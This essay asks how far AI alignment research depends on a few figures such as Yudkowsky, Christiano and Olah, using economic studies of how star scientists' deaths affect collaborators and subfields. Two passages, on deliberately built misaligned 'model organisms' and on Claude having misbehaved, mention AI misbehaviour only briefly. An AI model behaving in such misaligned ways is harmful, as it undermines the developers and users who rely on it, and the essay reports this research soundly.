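# How much the direction of alignment research depends on a few individual researchers

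## What it means for a research field to depend on a few people

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field grew up largely outside universities, and a small number of people started many of its main lines of work. It is hard to tell from the field alone how much its direction still depends on them, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Economists who study science have faced the same problem in medicine, mathematics and physics, and have found partial solutions.

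### The field and its agendas

Definitions of alignment vary somewhat. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, defines it in terms of human values rather than intentions. This is a wider aim, since an AI system can faithfully carry out its user's wishes and still do harm. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment team trains its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether they stay so in unusual circumstances. Some researchers use the word only for methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people, which would exclude much of this work. A narrower definition covers fewer people, so it makes the field look more dependent on each of them.

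Much of the work falls into five agendas, each with its own problem statement, methods and group of people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, so that it learns to produce what they prefer. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. In the fourth agenda, researchers deliberately produce misaligned models to see how bad behaviour arises and whether training removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In the fifth, theorists try to define alignment mathematically and look for methods that would keep working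 however capable a system became.

Most alignment research happens in AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Universities do less. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, but many academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject until recently, and universities now lack the resources to train the largest models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer. Government bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and do some research. Staff move between all these organisations. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture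 clash*).

### Six people

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and modern alignment research grew from his work there. Many of today's prominent researchers say his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center again, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the notes and transcript of a podcast interview. In September, he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he would join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee.

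Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, named mechanistic interpretability and led much of its early work. Neel Nanda works on the same agenda at Google DeepMind. In October 2026, while he was there, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered his dispute with Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire over whether most single neurons in a language model are readable.

Jan Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind and then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. He now co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *Jan Leike*, an undated profile by MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, is best known for experiments on misaligned models. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described Hubinger as leading alignment science there. The two descriptions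 are consistent if the men share the job, but Leike's profile may be out of date.

None of them thinks the problem is close to solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under his username evhub, Hubinger judged most current models to be pretty well aligned and explained why he still worried about later ones. By September 2026 he was writing that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. It matters who chooses the research agenda because nobody knows which one will work. A field that concentrates on the approaches a few people favor may be leaving the right one unexplored, or it may be getting further than a scattered field would.

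### Concentration, influence and dependence

People who write about the field often treat three different claims as one. Concentration means that a few people or organisations do most of the work. Influence means that what a few people say, fund or teach changes what others work on. Dependence, the strongest claim, means that without those people the field would have worked on different things or reached the same things much later.

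The essay in Transformer moves from a claim about concentration to a claim about what a different community would have done. It starts from a small, homogeneous community that values speed and familiarity, and concludes that research therefore "coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely". This implies that a larger and more mixed community would have spread its bets. That may be true, but large academic fields also cluster, as machine learning has around language models, so the community's small size is not enough by itself to support the conclusion.

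Physics has a clear example of research that was concentrated in a few people but depended little on them. In 1964 six people, in three separate groups, worked out how the particles that carry forces can have mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published in August. Peter Higgs, whose name the mechanism now bears, followed in the autumn, as did Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble. Without Higgs, the mechanism would still have been published that summer. Without any of the six, it would probably have appeared soon afterwards, since two students in Moscow, Alexander Migdal and Alexander Polyakov, found it independently in 1965. The field depended more on Higgs for his explicit remark that the theory implied a new particle, which physicists then spent decades looking for. Without him, it might have taken a while for someone else to point this out.

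RLHF is harder to judge. Patel credits Christiano with having "invented RLHF" in his written notes, and with having "helped invent" it in the recorded introduction. According to the MATS profile, Leike prototyped the method at DeepMind. Both men were among the six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind, of the 2017 paper that made it work with modern neural networks, and W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained software agents on human feedback almost a decade before. With that many people near the idea, the technique probably didn't need any one of them. More likely, it would have come later, or people with no interest in alignment would have developed it for other purposes. A three-year delay would matter much more in AI than in particle physics, because it spans several generations of AI models.

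A few people can influence a field without the field depending on them, and the recent history of mechanistic interpretability shows how hard it is to tell influence from dependence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the surge of interest in that agenda on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Even if he is right, a surge might have come without Anthropic, because neural networks were becoming more powerful and nobody understood how they worked internally.

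Interpretability teams at two companies then changed direction within about a year of each other. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had long aimed to fully understand how models work, but now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

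The sequence of dates fits two explanations: Nanda's team led and Anthropic followed, or both teams responded to the same changes in the models. The reasons Lindsey gives would have applied to any such team. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less, and Claude had misbehaved in ways that someone had to explain. On the second explanation, the turn would have come without Nanda, perhaps a few months later.

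A field can also depend on a few people even when paper counts show little concentration. Yudkowsky, for example, writes few of the alignment papers now published, but if his essays brought in a good share of the people who run the field, the field may owe more to him than to its most prolific author.

### Comparing the field with one that never existed

A claim of dependence needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the person or event in question. When a scientist leaves a field, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what the field produces afterwards and Y₀ is what it would have produced in the same years had the scientist stayed. Only Y₁ can be observed, so Y₀ has to be estimated from other evidence.

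Comparing the field before and after someone leaves is an unreliable substitute, because whatever made them leave may also have changed the field. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. If work at a company changes after such a resignation, the resignation may have caused the change, or whatever prompted it may have caused both. Scientists also retire when little is left to discover in their topic, and move when a rival offers more money for work that was already growing. A researcher who changes employers also keeps working, as Leike did after OpenAI, so the field has not lost them.

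Sudden deaths avoid most of these problems. A decline in a scientist's topic does not cause a heart attack or a car crash, so the timing of the death is almost unrelated to where the research was heading. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because something outside the researchers' control divides people into affected and unaffected groups, roughly as a lottery would. The death has to be unexpected because during a long illness a scientist hands over students and winds up projects, and collaborators start to look elsewhere, so measuring from the date of death would miss part of the effect.

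Even a sudden death happens in a year when other things change. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in groups that suffered a loss with the change in similar groups that did not. Take some invented numbers for research groups that lost a leading scientist and for groups matched to them on size, age and past output:

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
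|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lost a scientist | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Matched groups | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The affected groups go from ten papers a year to eight, but the matched groups also drop, from ten to nine, perhaps because grants are harder to get. Subtracting the matched groups' change from the affected groups' change gives (8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −1. The estimated effect of the death is a loss of one paper a year, about 11% of the nine that the affected groups would otherwise have published.

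Comparing 8 with 9 and ignoring the earlier years would give the same answer here, but only because both sets of groups started at 10. If the matched groups had gone from 12 to 11, the later years alone would suggest a loss of three papers. Difference-in-differences would still give a loss of one, because it removes any gap that existed at the start.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the affected groups would have followed the same path as the matched ones if nobody had died. Economists call this parallel trends. If the affected groups would have lost two papers anyway, the death had no effect. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, but it is easier to accept if the output of both sets of groups rose and fell together for a decade and diverged only after the death. They also need data on many deaths, since any single group may have a bad year for unrelated reasons.

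The matched groups must also be unaffected by the scientist's death, a condition that is hard to meet in a small field. Suppose the matched groups in the table published one paper fewer because they, too, had relied on the dead scientist's advice. Then the true effect on the affected groups is −2, and the method finds half of it. If the matched groups had instead picked up the dead scientist's projects and published more as a result, the method would exaggerate the damage. In alignment research, it would be hard to find a comparison group unaffected by a prominent researcher's death, because the field has some hundreds of people who read the same few authors and have often worked together.

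Studying what happens after a scientist dies also can't show whether the field needed that scientist in the first place, because the scientist's books, former students and institutions remain. If Yudkowsky vanished tomorrow and nothing changed, alignment research might still have needed his writing to reach anything like its present form. The method measures what a field loses when a leading figure stops working. The best evidence on that comes from the life sciences, which have enough laboratories, and enough sudden deaths among their leading scientists, to repeat the comparison many times.

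## What happens to a lost scientist's collaborators and students

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) found in *Superstar Extinction* that when a leading life scientist dies suddenly, their coauthors' output falls by 5 to 8% and does not recover. Most later studies of scientists' deaths have borrowed their design. The figure is an average over thousands of collaborators. Some lost nothing and others lost about a sixth of their output, depending on who they were and what the star had been giving them.

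### How much collaborators lose

Azoulay and two fellow economists started from a list of 10,349 life scientists they called "superstars", about 5% of the profession. Each scientist met at least one of seven conditions. Four were based on a whole career: very high citation counts, many patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or large grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. The other three were awards for promising scientists at an earlier stage. The list therefore includes every US-based winner of the Nobel Prize in medicine since 1975, but also people who had only just set up their first laboratory.

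From this list they picked the 248 scientists who had died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. Obituaries usually give the cause of death, and the economists dropped 136 people whose colleagues could have expected their deaths. On average, the other 112 died at 57, after publishing about 140 papers and receiving about $11 million in NIH grants. One was Jeffrey Isner, a pioneer of gene therapy at Tufts University, who died of a heart attack at 54.

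In this study, a collaborator is anyone who had written at least one paper with the star and held a post at an American medical school. There were 5,267 of them, an average of 47 per star. The economists paired almost all of them with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had lived. They matched the pairs on career stage, past and current output, how often and how recently each had written with their star, and the stars' citation counts. They measured output by counting papers, weighting each by its journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations the journal's articles receive. This is crude, since a dull paper in a famous journal counts for more than a good one in an obscure journal.

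After the death, collaborators' weighted output fell by 8.2% relative to that of matched scientists. Part of the fall came from losing papers they would have written with the star. Without papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%, so collaborators also did less well in work the star had no formal part in. To check their method, the economists assigned made-up death dates to the matched group and repeated the analysis. They found no effect, as expected if the method works.

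The loss built up slowly, becoming statistically clear three to four years after the death, with no sign of recovery later. This does not look like the effect of grief, which would have done its damage early and then faded. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators can keep drawing on the star's last ideas for a while, and that many do not feel the absence until they next apply for a grant, which happens every three to five years. Anyone who had checked on these people after a year would have concluded that they were fine. It would be easy to make the same mistake about the effect of a researcher's departure from an AI company last year.

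Azoulay and colleagues' estimate of the fall in collaborators' output shrank as they revised their paper. Their December 2007 draft covered 137 stars and estimated a fall of 8 to 18%. A year later they had 161 stars and a fall of 5 to 10%. They then restricted the sample to sudden deaths, and the version they published in 2010 has 112 stars and a fall of 5 to 8%. Even this may be a little low. When they kept only scientists at least three steps apart in the co-authorship network, the estimated loss grew, probably because the deaths had also hurt some of the comparison group.

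Losses were similar or larger in other samples. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied the co-authors of 149 immunologists, eminent or not, who died between 1978 and 2008. The co-authors' weighted output fell by 11%, excluding papers written with the dead scientist. Oettl thinks the true loss may be larger because he could not always tell sudden deaths from expected ones.

*Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Most of those who died were not stars, and they had applied for 2.5 patents on average. The study matched each of them to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of applications, and compared the two sets of co-inventors. Eight years after the death, co-inventors' patents, weighted by citations, were 15% below what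 they would otherwise have been. Their earnings were 4% lower, or about $7,000 a year. The loss built up gradually.

Inventors' output can fall by 15% after they lose an ordinary partner, so a fall in output after a star leaves does not show that the star was exceptional. Among academics, though, ordinary losses seem to do little harm. Oettl found no clear change among co-authors when the immunologist who died was neither very productive nor known for helping others.

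### Ideas, connections and teamwork

A star might give collaborators ideas, use influence with funding bodies and journals to help them, or do a part of a joint project that nobody else on the team can do. Losing each kind of help when the star dies would hurt a different group most, and Azoulay and colleagues compared the groups. The percentages below follow from their regression coefficients.

| Collaborators who... | Their loss | Loss of the comparison group |
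|---|---|---|
| had written ten or more papers with the star (compared with one or two) | 10% | 7% |
| had published with the star in the last three years | 10% | 8% |
| had trained under the star | 3% | 8% |
| worked at the star's institution | 5% | 9% |
| had a star in the top quarter for NIH funding | 9% | 7% |
| had a star in the top quarter for centrality in the co-authorship network | 9% | 6% |
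| had a star in the top quarter for citations | 11% | 3% |
| were in the top quarter for overlap with the star's topics | 17% | 6% |
| had only ever shared the middle of an author list with the star | none | 9% |

Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in topic overlap is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and those in citations and author position are significant only at a looser one.

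Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the rest, which suggests that the losses did not come mainly from missing the star's work on joint projects. Most pairs had no project under way when the star died, and their last joint paper was, on average, nine years old.

The star's connections do not explain much of the loss either. Collaborators did not clearly lose more when the star was well funded or was a broker, someone who lies on the shortest co-authorship paths between other people. It also made no difference whether the star had recently sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications. Azoulay and colleagues could not test every kind of favour, and some stars may have had friends at journals who could help their collaborators.

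The economists conclude that collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. They measured closeness in ideas by the share of a collaborator's subject terms that also appeared on the star's papers, ignoring joint ones. Staff at the National Library of Medicine attach these terms to every medical paper, choosing from a list of about 25,000. The quarter of collaborators with the most overlap lost 17%, against 6% for everyone else. The economists put the extra loss at 12.2%, though their coefficients imply about 11%. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall. The difference is only just statistically significant, and when the economists split collaborators into four groups by overlap, they could not rule out that all four had lost the same.

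Collaborators lost nothing if they and the star had only ever been middle authors on the papers they shared. In the life sciences, the last author usually runs the laboratory and the first did much of the work, so two middle authors may barely have met. The other collaborators had therefore probably benefited in part from dealing with the star in person.

Si and Wang's *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (July 2026) returned to the question using data on 63 life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and about 9,000 of their co-authors. It treated two scientists as close if the journals they publish in tend to cite the same other journals. The co-authors closest to the scientist who died lost 18% of their impact-weighted output and 11% of their highly cited papers, compared with co-authors at a middling distance. This supports the explanation based on ideas.

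The raw number of papers, however, fell by 11% among the closest co-authors and 13.5% among the most distant, while the middle group published as much as before. Si and Wang suggest that distant co-authors had relied on the star for skills they lacked. The evidence for the loss among distant co-authors is weaker, because a formal test could not confirm that the closest and most distant co-authors lose the most. One method, applied to the distant co-authors alone, even showed a rise in output, which Si and Wang attribute to the method. Their sample may also over-represent research groups that fell apart, because they found candidates by looking for people whose output fell from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three. That search would have missed a scientist whose laboratory went on publishing their projects after they died.

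Oettl asked whether it matters how much a scientist helped others, apart from how much they published. He collected the acknowledgements from 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. He counted immunologists as helpful if, in at least one year, they were in the top fifth for acknowledgements received, and as productive if they had reached the top 5% for citations and for weighted papers. Of the 149 who died, 35 were both helpful and productive. Another 28, whom Oettl calls mavens, were helpful but of average productivity, and 17 "lone wolves" were productive but no more helpful than average.

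When an immunologist who was both productive and helpful died, co-authors' weighted output fell by 20%. It fell by 10% after a maven's death and rose by 12% after a lone wolf's, although mavens had published only 27 papers on average, against 59 for lone wolves. The rise deserves little weight because there were so few lone wolves, and it was no longer statistically clear when Oettl analysed all 149 deaths together. It is more plausible that lone wolves' deaths did their co-authors no great harm.

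Oettl also found that the gap depended on the kind of help the scientist had given. It was largest after the deaths of people thanked for advice and criticism and smaller for those who had supplied cells or antibodies. There was no detectable gap for those who had given routine technical help. Thanks are an imperfect measure of help, because authors also thank people for being influential. Still, the pattern fits what Azoulay and colleagues found, since advice and criticism consist largely of ideas. It also means that publication counts could miss the people whose loss would do the most harm.

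Jaravel and colleagues found that an inventor's death mainly hurt people who had worked a lot with that inventor, and that most of the loss consisted of patents the two would have filed together. Survivors' patenting with other people also declined, but much less. The researchers favour the explanation that partners learn how to work together over several projects and have to start again with someone new. Inventors also change partners slowly. The typical inventor belonged to only one team, and in the comparison group, new co-inventors contributed to only about a quarter of later patents.

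The age of the lost partner may also matter. *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024) examines several possible reasons, including that younger inventors have more recent knowledge, which may be more useful for the technologies people are now trying to patent.

The studies probably disagree about teamwork because the people in them work differently. Medical professors often run their own laboratories, and those in the sample had, on average, written fewer than three papers with the star, so they had little joint work to lose. Inventors depend on the same few partners for much of their work. Alignment researchers at an AI company, who share code, models and computing time, are probably more like the inventors, while theorists who work separately and comment on each other's drafts are more like the professors.

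### Colleagues down the corridor

Working at the same institution as a star scientist seems to matter less than collaborating with one. Azoulay and colleagues found that when a star died, the output of co-authors at the star's institution fell no more than that of other co-authors. They note that this is hard to interpret, because the institution may have done something to make up for the death. A better test would look at everyone in the star's department, including people who had never written a paper with the star.

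The Nazi purge of German universities makes such a test possible. Under a 1933 law, the government dismissed people it classed as non-Aryan or politically unreliable from public posts, including those at universities. According to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚 [Onozuka], 2012), a Japanese review of the main study, 13 to 18% of university researchers were dismissed in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars while others at the same university lost nobody. The dismissed scientists had better records than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes. Most emigrated at once and hardly ever worked again with the people who stayed.

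Waldinger (2009) followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that those who stayed became less productive when their department lost colleagues in the purge, however good those colleagues had been. In *Peer effects in science*, he also looked only at people in the same specialty and department, such as all the theoretical physicists in one physics department, and the result was the same. But purged departments had vacant chairs and spare laboratory space, which may have hidden some of the damage.

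According to Jaravel and colleagues' summary of Waldinger's estimates, researchers who lost a co-author of average quality did publish less, by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. These declines are larger than the 5 to 8% for American life scientists, but the German scientists also faced worse circumstances. They often lost several colleagues within two years, and their country was cutting itself off from much of the scientific world.

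Inventors show the same contrast between partners and mere coworkers. Jaravel and colleagues found no comparable loss among people who had worked at the same firm as the dead inventor but never shared a patent with them, or among the co-inventors of the dead inventor's co-inventors.

If alignment research works the same way, losing a leading researcher would hurt the people who worked directly with them and leave the rest of the organisation mostly unchanged. But the head of a research team at an AI company often decides what its members work on, which one professor does not usually do for another. None of these studies isolates what happens to a team when it loses the person who sets its direction.

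### Students, and what an average hides

Doctoral students suffered when German departments lost their best people. According to an early version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of a department's faculty was very important for how its doctoral students turned out, but it didn't affect its professors' output. Waldinger's explanation is that students, unlike professors, do not yet belong to a professional network outside their own university, so they may not know anyone elsewhere to write to.

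Azoulay and colleagues could not measure this effect, because their data cover only people who already had academic posts and so omit students who lost a supervisor and gave up science. Collaborators who had trained under the star lost 3%, less than the rest, but this does not show that students cope well. These were former students who had gone on to get faculty jobs, and the economists left out anyone less than five years past their degree.

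Even among people with academic posts, the loss shrank steadily with the collaborator's age, and the economists could no longer detect it among those more than 25 years past their degree. The loss was 15% for the collaborators, a little over a quarter of the sample, who had worked with no other elite scientist. Having their own NIH grant did not protect collaborators, but the most eminent, the 8.5% who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences or held one of two major research awards, lost almost nothing.

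Losses that look small for each person can add up. Suppose that a star has 20 collaborators and each of them produces 6% less after the star has gone:

20 × 0.06 = 1.2

Every year, the group loses as much work as 1.2 of its members would normally produce, in addition to the star's own work. The average star in *Superstar Extinction* had 47 collaborators, so a 5% loss each comes to about 2.4 researcher-years of work a year. The 5% figure is the right one because it excludes papers written with the star, which would otherwise be counted twice. Both estimates are too high if some collaborators would have written the missing papers together. They also cover only the star's circle. Outsiders tend to publish more in a star's field after the star dies, so the field as a whole may lose less.

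The average counts ordinary and important papers equally. Azoulay and colleagues had detailed citation counts for the collaborators who were themselves on the elite list. These collaborators published 6 to 9% fewer papers at most citation levels, but 15% fewer papers in the most cited 1%. In a field where nobody knows which approach will work, a shortage of exceptional papers could matter more than a general shortage.

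The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. Suppose that 19 of the 20 collaborators lose 1% each, and the last, a student whose only supervisor was the star, leaves research altogether. The group then loses 19 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.19 researcher-years a year, almost the same as before, and the average loss is again 6%. But most of the loss is now one person's whole career in the field, rather than a small drop in everybody's output, and any agenda that the student might have started is lost too. Alignment research is a young field with few people 25 years past their degrees, so its researchers are probably more often in the student's position than the medical professors were.

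## What happens to a field's agenda and to newcomers from outside

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it, not because the opponents change their minds. This idea is known as Planck's principle, often shortened to "science progresses one funeral at a time." If Planck was right, the death of a leading scientist could do a field some good even while it harms the people who worked with them.

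There is only weak evidence for Planck's assumption that older scientists resist new ideas. Age made little difference to how readily scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution, and older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Changing fields may matter more than age. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) suggests that scientists who keep moving between fields may stay innovative for longer than those who stay in one, because they are less attached to the literature they trained on.

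A leading scientist could hold a field back without resisting anything, if other people avoid the field because of them. The studies of collaborators can't show whether this happens, because they leave out everyone who never worked with that scientist.

### Testing Planck's principle on 452 deaths

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at what outsiders do after a star scientist dies. They studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger when they died. About 41% died suddenly and 51% after a long illness, and the main results held for both kinds of death.

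The economists defined a star's field by the content of papers, because citations and co-authorship were among the things they wanted to measure. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was last author, and so probably ran the laboratory. For each one, they used a PubMed tool that finds similar papers by comparing titles, abstracts and subject terms. PubMed is the US government's database of medical research. Each of the star's papers, together with the papers similar to it, made up one subfield.

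Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, died in 2003. In the previous five years he had been last author on 12 papers, each of which defines a subfield. One is a 1998 article in *Science* on how budding yeast produces spores. PubMed lists 72 papers related to it, some by Herskowitz's collaborators and some by people he may never have met.

Subfields of this kind are tiny. The 452 stars had 3,076 of them, averaging about 76 papers each when the star died. Half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers.

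To find comparison subfields, the economists searched for articles published in the same journal and year as each of the dead star's papers, but whose last author was a star who had lived. They kept articles with similar numbers of authors and citations, and with a last author within five years of the dead star's age. Herskowitz's yeast article had ten such matches, including a study of the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The economists then used PubMed to build a subfield around each match, which gave them 31,142 comparison subfields. Before the deaths, the number of papers had followed a similar path in both sets of subfields, which makes the assumption of parallel trends more plausible.

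Last, the economists left out the star's own papers and sorted the rest by author. A paper counted as the work of collaborators if any of its authors had ever written with the star, and as the work of outsiders otherwise. The economists could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or had NIH grants, so some of the star's foreign co-authors probably counted as outsiders.

### What outsiders did after a death

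After a star died, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield than expected from comparison subfields, while outsiders published 8.6% more. The collaborators' loss is much larger than the 5 to 8% in *Superstar Extinction*, probably because that figure covers everything they wrote, while this one covers only papers in the star's subfield. Some collaborators may have moved to other subfields.

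Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the outsiders' gain outweighs their loss. Of every 100 papers, 11 would have come from collaborators and 89 from outsiders:

11 × 0.793 + 89 × 1.086 ≈ 8.7 + 96.7 = 105.4

The economists estimate that the subfield therefore publishes 5.2% more than it otherwise would have, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out, at the usual significance threshold, that the total stayed the same. The American Economic Association's summary, *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), puts the growth at around 7% and quotes Azoulay as saying, "It's not a revolution." The economists' estimate excludes the papers that the star would have written, so a subfield that got much of its work from the star may have shrunk.

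The 8.6% is also a rise relative to subfields that were themselves declining. In the raw data, work on a topic peaks about two years before the star's death, or before the matching date for a star who lived, and then falls. Outsiders' output falls in both sets of subfields, but less steeply where the star has died. For the most part, these fields declined more slowly than they otherwise would have, rather than reviving as the study's title may suggest.

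The difference kept growing, and by the fifth year the extra papers from outsiders fully offset the drop in collaborators' papers. The number of NIH awards supporting outsiders' papers also rose, by 12%, while the number supporting collaborators' papers fell by 23%.

After a star died, most of the growth in the subfield's papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing there while the star was alive. This surprised Azoulay and colleagues, who had thought the star's rivals within the subfield might take over. Most of these newcomers already had careers in other subfields. Their total output did not rise after they arrived, so their papers on the star's topic replaced papers they would have written on something else, and medical research as a whole did not gain any papers.

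The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions. Outsiders published 9.5% more papers that closely resembled the star's, with no clear rise in papers at the edges of the subfield. But they drew on different literature. The number of outsiders' papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least one paper from it did not rise. Outsiders published 16% more papers that did not cite the star's work, twice the increase for papers that did. The newcomers also relied more on recent research. The subfields are so small that only about 5% of references were to papers within them to begin with, so citing work from outside was less of a break with the past than it may seem.

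Many of the extra papers were influential. Outsiders published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations among all medical papers from the same year, 26% more in the rest of the top 5%, and 13% more in the rest of the top quarter. Their output of less cited papers showed no clear change. In *Superstar Extinction*, collaborators' output had fallen most among the most cited papers, so outsiders may have replaced some of the field's best work as well as its ordinary work.

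These results only partly support Planck. He was describing a new truth held back by its opponents, but the newcomers rarely overturned anything. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether later authors who cited the newcomers had stopped citing earlier work, as they would after an upheaval, and found no sign that they had. Most of the effect also came from stars who died relatively young. For older stars it was small and uncertain, the opposite of what one would expect if older scientists were blocking younger ones.

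### Why outsiders had stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues think stars did little to keep outsiders out by turning down their grant applications and papers, because few of the stars were in a position to do it. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited a journal. Removing these six hardly changes the results. This doesn't rule out informal influence, since a famous scientist can recommend rejecting a paper without being the journal's editor.

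The star's fame seems to matter more. Outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, but by only 4% after the deaths of other stars, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The economists suggest that outsiders expect to gain little from challenging a famous scientist and choose another topic, which could happen even if nobody turned them away.

Another possible explanation is that a very productive star reaches the best problems first, so others have more to do once the star stops working. If so, one might expect the newcomers to continue the star's projects. The growth was strongest in papers that did not cite the star, which fits deterrence better, but the two explanations are hard to separate with publication data.

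Even after a star dies, the field itself or the star's allies may discourage newcomers. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields of the more cited stars at the median on each of six measures. The table gives the rise in outsiders' papers on each side of each split, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Measure used to split the subfields | Rise below the median | Rise above the median |
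|---|---|---|
| How closely the subfield's papers resembled the star's | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references that pointed inside the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| How often two co-authors of the same person had also written together | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Number of the star's collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

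The top three rows measure coherence, meaning the extent to which people in the subfield agree on its questions and methods or work mainly with each other. The other three measure the power of the star's allies. The economists had no full record of journal editors, so they counted editorials, which editors write more often than other scientists do.

In all six comparisons, more outsiders came in when the field was looser or the star's allies were weaker. But according to the economists, the differences in coherence are not statistically significant, and not all of the differences in allies' power are either. The 8% fall where allies sat on grant panels comes from fewer than a tenth of these subfields and could easily be chance. Fields also don't become tight-knit at random, so tight-knit fields may differ in other ways that put newcomers off, such as requiring skills that take years to learn.

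Powerful insiders sometimes help the people who will replace them. Leonard Bloomfield's followers dominated American linguistics until Noam Chomsky's generative grammar displaced their approach. Murray's *Theory Groups in the Study of Language in North America* shows that early generative work on syntax grew out of the older school and that the school's gatekeepers promoted it. One of them was Bernard Bloch, who edited the journal *Language* for many years. Yet the generative grammarians increasingly described their work as a revolution, so newcomers' accounts of how hard it was to get in may exaggerate the resistance they met.

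A star can also narrow a field by being admired. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) compares academics by how strongly a superstar had inspired their work. Those who drew most on a superstar received more citations and individually wrote on a more varied set of topics, but as a group they added little that was new. High citation counts are therefore not proof that the newcomers' papers in Azoulay and colleagues' study were original, although the newcomers' use of more recent and unfamiliar literature suggests that many were.

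None of this shows that science would be better off without stars. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* says in its 2018 working-paper version that "we are not arguing that stars are a net negative for scientific progress", and calls that quite unlikely given what the stars had achieved. Its criticism is that stars tend to keep their commanding position "a bit too long". The study measures a field only around the end of a star's career, when the star's most important contributions may be decades old. Some of the newcomers also became stars, and Azoulay told the AEA that contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

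### When nobody comes in

The life sciences have a large supply of potential newcomers. American medical schools and academic medical centres employed more than 200,000 faculty in 2015, so when a subfield lost its star, someone in a neighbouring one could usually move in. A field with few neighbours, or whose ideas few outsiders know, may have fewer people able to do so. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), which used data on subfields that had lost a star, treats the narrow spread of a subfield's ideas as a warning that interest in it may later collapse.

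The best-known case of a specialty that died out is invariant theory, a branch of mathematics. It studies quantities that stay the same when someone rewrites an algebraic expression in new variables. For the expression ax² + bxy + cy², one such quantity is b² − 4ac. In x² − y², a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1, so b² − 4ac = 4. Replacing x with x + y gives (x + y)² − y² = x² + 2xy, where a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, and b² − 4ac is still 4.

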